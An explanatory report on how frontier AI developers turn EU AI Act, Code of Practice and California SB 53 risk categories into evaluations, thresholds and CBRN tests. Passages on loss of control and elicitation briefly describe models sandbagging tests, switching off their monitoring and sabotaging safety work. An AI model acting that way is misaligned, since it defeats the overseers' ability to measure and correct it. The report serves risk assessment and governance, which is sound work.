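# How frontier AI developers turn broad legal risk categories into concrete evaluations

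## What do the rules tell developers to assess, and what do they leave undefined?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing a new model, most of them run evaluations to test whether it could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer network, or work around the people supervising it. For several years, the companies themselves chose which risks to test for. Laws that have taken effect in the European Union and California since August 2025 now require them to assess certain broad categories of risk and report the results. The laws describe each category in a few lines at most, so developers have to decide what to test, how to test it, and which result should delay a release.

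Developers began writing safety frameworks before the law required them. A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which risks a developer assesses, how it assesses them, and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these voluntary documents helped inform the rules in the EU, California and New York, all of which now require developers to write one.

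### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on the model to the people who use their products.

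Nearly all of this is a matter of degree, and Article 3(65) contains no figures. To decide which models to cover, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. That threshold measures the size of the training run and doesn't indicate which of the five harms the model might cause, or how badly.

Article 55 requires providers, the Act's word for developers that place a model on the EU market, to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The article doesn't specify which protocols to use. Providers can rely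 on a code of practice to show compliance until a European harmonised standard exists. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### Two tracks in the Code of Practice

That code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is relevant here, and it applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the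 safety chapter, adds that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories identify risks on two tracks. On one, they must always assess four specified systemic risks, which Appendix 1.4 of the chapter describes as follows:

- CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear): risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
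- Loss of control: the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible origins include misalignment (the model pursues something other than what people intended), deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own.
- Cyber offence: risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. The wording on barriers and impact is the same as for CBRN, with automated discovery of software vulnerabilities among the examples.
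- Harmful manipulation: the risk that a model makes possible a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at the people who take high-stakes decisions. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over long exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

Three of the four descriptions rely on the word "significantly", and none specifies an amount. The CBRN and cyber descriptions also imply a comparison because they refer to lowering barriers, but the drafters did not define the baseline. It could be a search engine, last year's models, or a competitor's model already on the market. The choice greatly affects measurements of uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available tools.

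The other track starts from the five open-ended types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which repeat the list in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. A signatory compiles a list of risks that its model might pose under each type, analyses them, and decides which are systemic. When compiling the list, signatories must draw on the examples provided. The examples cover major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They also cover illegal, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

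A risk on the list of examples does not automatically count as systemic. It must have the three essential characteristics that the drafters took from the Act: a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and the potential to spread at scale. Six further characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off other risks, weigh towards treating it as systemic. Signatories also consider a non-exhaustive catalogue of risk sources, covering 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as discriminatory bias) and 13 features of a model's design or setting. A developer that finds no systemic risk beyond the specified four has still followed the procedure if it did the analysis properly and described it to the regulator. Risks to fundamental rights fall under this more discretionary process, a decision that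 caused a dispute during the drafting.

### No named test, no score, no pass mark

For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must run "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations. Samwald and colleagues list some suitable methods, such as question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (adversarial testing by people who play the attacker) and studies of human uplift, but they do not name any specific benchmark or match methods to risks. The phrase "state of the art" gives limited help because its meaning changes with industry practice. The glossary defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that.

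Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. A one-word rating such as "moderate" is acceptable. The sample quantitative estimate is "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", with letters in place of figures.

These omissions were deliberate. The third draft, of March 2025, already said that the final Code should not be expected to contain performance indicators. The Code does set numbers elsewhere. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also defines the outside attackers against whom developers must secure their models as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such profile for someone who wants to poison people or spread propaganda.

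The rules set no pass mark and instead require signatories to define their own. For each identified risk, they must set "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger defined by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). For any other risk a signatory identifies, such as one to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, it may use other appropriate criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In every case the signatory chooses the tiers, the measurements and the safety margin, and must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

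A developer can address a risk category at one of three levels. It can test the model against a threshold, a capability or risk level fixed in advance that triggers a decision. It can test the model without a threshold, so no decision depends on the result. Or it can only describe the risk. The Code calls for the first level on the specified risks and leaves developers much more room on the others.

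There is a fair case for leaving the tests unspecified. Samwald and colleagues call the search for effective methods "an evolving challenge", and a benchmark score written into the Code in July 2025 would probably have become outdated quickly. But leaving them unspecified makes results harder to compare, because two developers can both follow the Code in good faith while testing quite different things and setting different thresholds.

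### California counts casualties

California's legislators took another approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", and the definition has numbers in it. The statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

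- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries often give the first figure as 50 deaths, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* does, but serious injuries also count. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

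SB 53's definition is much narrower than the European Code's. It omits harmful manipulation and harms to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Its single-incident rule would exclude most slow or diffuse harms even if the definition listed them. On a plain reading, its cyber clause covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Code also covers models that make human attackers more effective. SB 53 does give test designers a baseline for comparison that the Code lacks, because it excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type.

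SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties describes an amount of harm, which no test of a model can measure directly. A developer has to identify the capability that would make that harm foreseeable, then choose a task that tests for it and that a model can pass or fail. The law leaves those steps to the developer. Companies must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and they must comply with it. The law bans materially false statements about that compliance. The framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

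New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 and the same requirements for frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The December 2025 version used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The remaining differences between the two laws are mainly in reporting and enforcement, including a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

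### Three documents, only some of them public

Developers record their answers to these rules in three kinds of document, which are easy to confuse.

| Document | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's general method: risks, thresholds, safeguards, responsibilities | The AI Office receives the full version. California requires publication; the Code requires at most a public summary |
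| Model Report | The full risk assessment for one model, occasionally for several | The AI Office. The Code requires at most a public summary |
| System card (or model card) | Tests and safeguards for one model, as the developer presents them at release | Everyone |

In the Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report), signatories must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. They must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how they ran and scored each test. They must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they have supplied an interim version. Only national security law can justify redactions. Signatories must publish a summary, with sensitive material removed, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

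System cards began as a voluntary practice, but large developers can now use them to meet a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators, and lets them put this information in a system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as one document under two names, and mentions system cards as a further place where the company publishes details.

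If a system card has no test for a risk category, people outside the AI Office may not be able to tell from the public record whether the developer did nothing about that category or put its analysis in a Model Report they cannot see.

### The developers' compliance frameworks

Some developers now keep two frameworks, one voluntary and one written for regulators. In December 2025, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its means of complying with SB 53 and other regulation. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it believes best practice should be. The announcement listed the risks of cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. Anthropic later revised the framework, and the description in its *Voluntary commitments* now includes harmful manipulation.

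OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code, and the older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The new document's risk categories are only the Code's four specified risks. It defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm, including more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI took these figures from California's law, leaving out serious injuries, and applied them to a European term that has no figures of its own. The word "including" allows for other kinds of severe harm, for which the definition gives no figure.

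Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the preceding version and found thresholds covering misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation) and the use of AI to speed up AI research, with an exploratory section on misalignment. Its reviewers also noted that Google DeepMind attributed this selection to "early research" and described no formal process for making it.

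### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the code in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the safety chapter applies only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta declined to sign any of the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In August 2026, De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta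 lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* reported that Meta had accepted a different European code, on labelling AI-made content, but that code does not address systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

A company that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market has the same duties under Article 55 of the AI Act whether or not it has signed the Code. But a company that has not signed has not committed to treating the four specified risks as a minimum or to setting measurable tiers for them.

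## How does a legal category become a test with a pass mark?

A developer that has committed to measurable tiers still has to turn a phrase such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" into a score on a test. The safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets the order of the steps and leaves their content to the developer. The developer starts with a category and writes a risk scenario describing how a model could lead to that kind of harm. It then identifies the model property the scenario depends on, chooses a task that measures that property, sets a threshold, and decides what to do about the result. Each step requires a judgement on which competent people could differ. Careful work at a later step can't make up for an earlier mistake, because a test can accurately measure something that has little to do with the harm.

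### Choosing a scenario

Under Measure 2.2 of the Code, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. The Code doesn't specify how many scenarios they need or how detailed these should be. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives some examples in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In one, someone with basic biology knowledge uses a model's step-by-step guidance to develop a dangerous pathogen. In another, an AI system finds weaknesses in a power grid's networks and attacks several substations at once, leaving large population centres without power for more than a week.

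Both examples contain details that the legal text lacks: who or what acts, by what route, and with what outcome. These details determine the test. If the scenario is about a novice, testers must find out whether the model can replace missing expertise. Trained scientists already know the basics, so testers have to look for help with new or very difficult work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 developers' frameworks, quotes separate Meta scenarios for small groups with little skill and for well-resourced groups of experts.

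A developer can fail at this step by picturing the wrong attack. If it imagines one person typing questions into a chat window, its tests will miss a group that runs hundreds of copies of the model with access to software tools. The Code offers some protection by requiring signatories to gather evidence that doesn't depend on their own model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, and use it in designing their tests. They must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour they didn't expect, but a scenario that nobody thinks of is still unlikely to be tested.

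### Finding something to measure

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means tracing the pathways that could lead to the harm. In practice, the developer identifies where an attacker would currently fail and asks what a model would need to get the attacker past those points. The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (the tools and access it has) and effects.

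For weapons and cyberattacks, developers mostly assess capabilities. In a passage that METR quotes, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause it. Loss of control is harder to assess this way because it also depends on what a model tends to do. One model may be capable of switching off its monitoring but never try, while a less capable model tries repeatedly and fails. A test of capabilities alone would miss the second model's tendency to try.

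The developer then chooses a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the harmful one, because it can't ask testers to build a weapon. For example, it might ask the model to find the error in a written laboratory procedure, on the assumption that a model that can do this could also help someone whose experiment keeps failing. METR's sample framework lists published benchmarks that developers could use, such as the Virology Capabilities Test for biology and Cybench for cyber offence. It also warns that there is no "clear mapping from benchmark scores to capacity for real-world harm".

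The Code deals with this problem under external validity, which means that results are a good enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can show external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This helps a regulator see the gap but doesn't remove it. Internal validity is easier to achieve, and covers matters such as sample size, repeated runs, and making sure that the test questions weren't in the model's training data.

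### Getting the model to do its best

A model can score badly on a dangerous task for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse to answer. The testers may have written poor prompts or given it too little time, or the task may contain a bug. The model may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Getting past these obstacles is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

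Refusals are the simplest case. If a model declines to answer 45 of 100 questions, it can't score above 55%, whatever it knows. Developers therefore run many of these tests on a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training. This better estimates what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing its safeguards. The Code requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety measures. The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited.

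The Code also requires testers to be at least as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in the scenario, and to give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. METR's August 2025 version of the sample framework is more detailed. Testers would give the model extra training on the task, try different scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and read the transcripts to check for broken tasks. They would let the model keep working until its performance levels off, or until the computing costs as much as a skilled person would charge for the same job.

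Even then, somebody may find a better elicitation method after release. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do in real use. This is sensible, but it makes the result harder to compare with a threshold, because the developer knows the result may be too low.

### Setting the threshold

Most thresholds start as a written description. OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN, for instance, covers models that can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Tests can't measure "meaningful" directly, so OpenAI also decides in advance which scores on its proxy tests would indicate that a model may have reached the tier.

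Developers often take that score from a human baseline, the result that people get on the same task. A score of 60% is easier to interpret if specialists in the field also average 60%. The Code requires developers to report how their models compare with human baselines "where applicable", but doesn't specify who the people should be. A developer can choose the average expert or the best one, and can decide whether to let them use the internet. Anything that makes the test easier for the humans raises the pass mark.

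For uplift, the developer must also choose a baseline, because the Code doesn't define one. OpenAI measures its CBRN tier against the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Because the date is fixed, the test doesn't become easier to pass each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

Not all developers use numerical thresholds. According to METR's comparison, xAI sets quantitative thresholds, while Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to sort models into low, medium, high and critical risk. Microsoft says it needs flexibility because the understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily, but the number may be arbitrary. Qualitative descriptions can take more evidence into account, though they leave the developer to judge its own model. The Code requires tiers to be "measurable", which doesn't settle which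 approach developers should use.

### Why a high score proves less than a low one

Many of the tests developers run before release are rule-out tests. A low score shows that the model hasn't reached the threshold, but a high score doesn't show that it has. A low score supports that conclusion only if the harmful act requires the skill the test measures. If a model can't answer questions that every successful attacker would need answered, it can't guide someone through the whole attack. If it can answer them, it may still fail at something harder, such as spotting a mistake the user hasn't noticed.

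OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". A model passes such a test by completing the worrying task, so a pass suggests greater risk. The company looks for further evidence from red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists, and expensive third-party tests, then makes what it calls a holistic judgement.

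As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. So if a company states in a system card that it is treating a model as highly capable in biology, its tests may have found a dangerous ability, or the company may just no longer be able to rule one out.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is worried about a model guiding novices through laboratory work. The developer writes questions in which a procedure has gone wrong and the model has to identify the fix. Human experts score 60% on average (an invented figure), so the developer makes 60% the pass mark. It will rule out that the model has reached the risk threshold only if the model scores clearly below 60%.

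The model answers 52 of 100 questions correctly. That is less than 60%, but a different set of 100 questions could easily have given a different score. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.52 and n = 100, this gives a range of about 42% to 62%. The top of the range is above the pass mark, so the developer can't rule out that the model is as good as the experts.

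The developer then writes 300 more questions of the same kind, and the model gets 208 right out of 400. The score is still 52%, but the interval has shrunk to about 47% to 57%. The whole interval is now below the 60% threshold, so the developer can rule out that the model reaches it, even though the model hasn't changed. About 150 questions would have been enough at a score of 52%, but a score of 58% would require more than 2,300.

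This result depends on the safety margin. Suppose the developer thinks that better prompting after release could add five points to the score, and lowers the pass mark to 55% to allow for it. Then a score of 208 out of 400 (52%) no longer rules out the threshold, because the interval goes up to 57%, which is above the new pass mark. The expert score is uncertain too. If it came from ten people whose results had a standard deviation of 15 points, the true expert average could plausibly be from about 49% to 71%.

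The calculation also assumes that the questions are relevant to the harm. If novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on skill, which written advice doesn't give them, a model could score 90% and add very little to the danger. If they can get troubleshooting help elsewhere and need the model for a workable plan, a model that scores 47% could still be dangerous. When the task is a poor proxy, writing more questions won't help, because developers would learn as little about harm from a score of 208 out of 400 as from 52 out of 100.

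### From a result to a decision

The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a test result only describes a model. To make that estimate, a developer also needs to know things that no model test can measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would fail for other reasons. Measure 3.4 therefore requires signatories to combine their test results with the scenarios, outside evidence and information about serious incidents. This is probably the least reliable step in the process, because there are few past cases of the worst harms to learn from.

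Signatories then compare the risk with their tiers, allowing a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to cover improvements in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. Developers choose how wide the margin is, so a developer that wanted to release a model could pick a narrow one and defend it in good faith.

A developer can usually still release a model that reaches a threshold. If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 lets the developer restrict access or add safeguards, assess the risk again, and proceed once the risk is acceptable. In METR's sample framework, the developer can release a model that reaches the lower cyber tier, but first has to secure it against theft, check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities, watch for criminal use, and train and filter the model against harmful output.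 The release decision then depends on whether those safeguards work, so the Code requires developers to test them too, including against people trying to break them.

Developers have to judge a model's overall risk as well as each risk separately. The Code doesn't explain how to combine a small chance of a pandemic with a larger chance of a cyberattack. METR points to a proposal for an overall limit, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

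After release, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, and repeat the full assessment after important changes to the model or its use. At a meeting of signatories in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways in which data on real-world use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such data could show that a proxy was poor, but only after people have started using the model.

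### How METR fills in the template

METR wrote its sample framework from the point of view of an imaginary developer that wants to follow the Code and California's SB 53. METR doesn't believe that the document reduces risks to acceptable levels. The sample is still useful, because it shows how far a knowledgeable outside group could get in turning the four specified risks into numbers. The version of November 2025 has these tiers:

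| Risk | What the model could do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, lower tier | Carry out damaging attacks for no more than human experts would cost | 50% success on challenges that take a median expert 8 hours |
| Cyber offence, higher tier | Run sophisticated attacks lasting several days | 50% success on challenges that take a median expert 40 hours |
| CBRN | Guide non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people | Scores similar to those of three named models from 2025 |
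| Loss of control: AI research | Speed up AI development beyond what oversight can handle | 50% success on projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or more than doubling researchers' speed |
| Loss of control: sabotage | Undermine safety-critical work inside the company | Any of six signs, including 80% success on software tasks longer than 8 hours |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Left blank |

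The cyber tiers come closest to what the Code seems to call for. A developer can run the challenges, time human experts on them, and see whether a model reaches the threshold. The weak point is the link between eight hours of expert work and serious damage, which METR mostly asserts rather than demonstrates.

METR's sample framework takes its pass mark for CBRN from other companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each decided, as a precaution, that one of its models might have reached its own biological threshold. Under the framework, any model that does about as well as those models on the same kinds of test counts as having reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory, shows otherwise. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it relies on precautionary decisions by companies that had not established that their models were dangerous.

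The threshold for AI research shows how much room the Code leaves. In METR's August version, a model reached the tier if it could complete projects that take experts eight hours. Three months later, the figure was 40 hours, with stronger protection against theft for models that reached the tier. The Code had not changed, and both versions satisfy its requirement for a measurable tier. A model that could complete 20-hour projects would have reached the tier in August, but in November it would have done so only if it also doubled researchers' speed.

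For harmful manipulation, METR copies the Code's description and notes that a developer should define a measurable tier, but leaves an ellipsis where the tier should be. It lists safeguards, such as monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, and names two studies of AI persuasion as possible tests. The August version has no manipulation scenario either. A developer that followed the sample would therefore have tests and safeguards but wouldn't know which result should lead to which safeguard.

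METR leaves other blanks for the developer to fill in. The economic damage in the cyber scenarios is written as "$X billion", and the forecast of when a model will reach the next tier has dots in place of the probability and the number of months. The developer also has to supply its own reasons for when it runs the lighter tests. For the open-ended categories, such as fundamental rights, the sample repeats the duty to look for further risks but gives no example of a tier.

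### Three levels of testing

To place a risk category at one of the three levels of testing, an outside reader needs the following published evidence for each model.

- **Tested against a threshold.** The developer fixed a capability or risk level before testing and stated what it would do if a model reached it. It has also published a result for this model and said whether the model reached the level. "We could not rule it out" is an acceptable answer.
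- **Tested without a threshold.** The developer has published a result for this model and explained what the test measured, but it had not tied any result to a decision in advance. A statement that the model did better than its predecessor belongs here, as does a refusal rate with no minimum attached.
- **Described only.** The developer discusses the risk, or its policies and safeguards, and gives no test result for this model.

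If a safety framework contains a threshold but the system card has no matching result, the category counts as only described for that model. A threshold stated in words can qualify for the highest level if the developer explains how the evidence led to its verdict. Plans to monitor a model after release don't count as a test. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control but none for harmful manipulation, so even an excellent manipulation test would have no threshold under that framework.

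The levels measure how far a developer has gone in turning a category into an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A poor proxy with an arbitrary pass mark can reach the highest level.

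## How is weapons risk tested, and why is most of the testing about biology?

Developers have gone further in turning CBRN risk into tests with published scores than they have with the Code's other three specified risks. Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, compare their models with human experts, and explain which safeguards follow from the results. But nearly all the scores come from biology tests, and the two companies publish almost nothing comparable on radiological or nuclear weapons.

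### Three sets of thresholds

The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon |
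| OpenAI | Tier 2: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tier 3: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Google | Tracked level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Uplift level 1: helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

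OpenAI also has a tier 1, for models that add little to public information or give experts minor help. Its system cards use the names High and Critical from the older Preparedness Framework, whose definitions closely match tiers 2 and 3.

Anthropic and OpenAI separate their levels by the user's skill and by whether the weapon is new. Google separates its two levels by the amount of harm, and both levels concern actors with low to medium resources. A model that helped a well-funded laboratory invent a new pathogen would count towards Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's tier 3 but, on a plain reading, towards neither of Google's levels.

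Google added its lower level in April 2026. It also sets alert thresholds to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind built its scenarios from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" and used them as a rough guide to which scenarios mattered most.

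### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how useful the model was. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 this way, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Participants mostly used an earlier helpful-only version with web search and research tools. They rated uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). A separate scale from 0 to 3 measured the plan's feasibility.

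The biology experts gave a median uplift score of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4. The experts thought the scenarios they had developed with the model were largely feasible.

Red-teaming can reveal problems that a question set would miss. Reviewers found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten, figures that were guesses, and a tendency for the model to reassure users until they objected. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. The method's weakness is that it relies on the opinions of a few people, and the chemists' ratings spanned most of the scale.

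Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise with Frontier Design Group that paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a fictional crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

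Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. Because CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, the result is evidence that the model is getting closer to that threshold. The evidence is limited because there were only five teams and protecting a crop is a different task from making a weapon.

### Uplift trials

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group the model and another group only other tools, set both the same task, and compare the results. This is the most direct way to measure whether a model lowers what the Code calls "barriers to entry", but the recent system cards report little from such trials. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1 but gives no separate participant numbers or scores for any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to earlier studies in real laboratories and says that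 further ones could change the company's verdict.

Release schedules make such trials difficult. SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biology tests and runs them on developers' models, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Eighteen days is enough time to run question sets, but hardly enough to recruit novices and test them in a laboratory.

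### Automated question sets

Question sets are quick to run and easy to repeat. OpenAI uses four of them to judge whether a model has reached High. It assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and seldom write down. For three of the sets, the threshold is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score experts get when their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer.

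These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Test | Questions | Experts in the baseline | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published procedures | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 60 | Not given | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
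| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four results as above the threshold, but the tacit-knowledge result is above it only because OpenAI treats refusals as correct answers. This adjustment raises the score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions, many of which the model might have got wrong. OpenAI reasonably presents the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, but testing a helpful-only model would have shown more directly how many of those questions the model could answer.

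Astra scored below the threshold only on ProtocolQA, and that result isn't conclusive. With 108 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the adjusted score runs from about 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. OpenAI also suspects that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between strong models, and may retire both.

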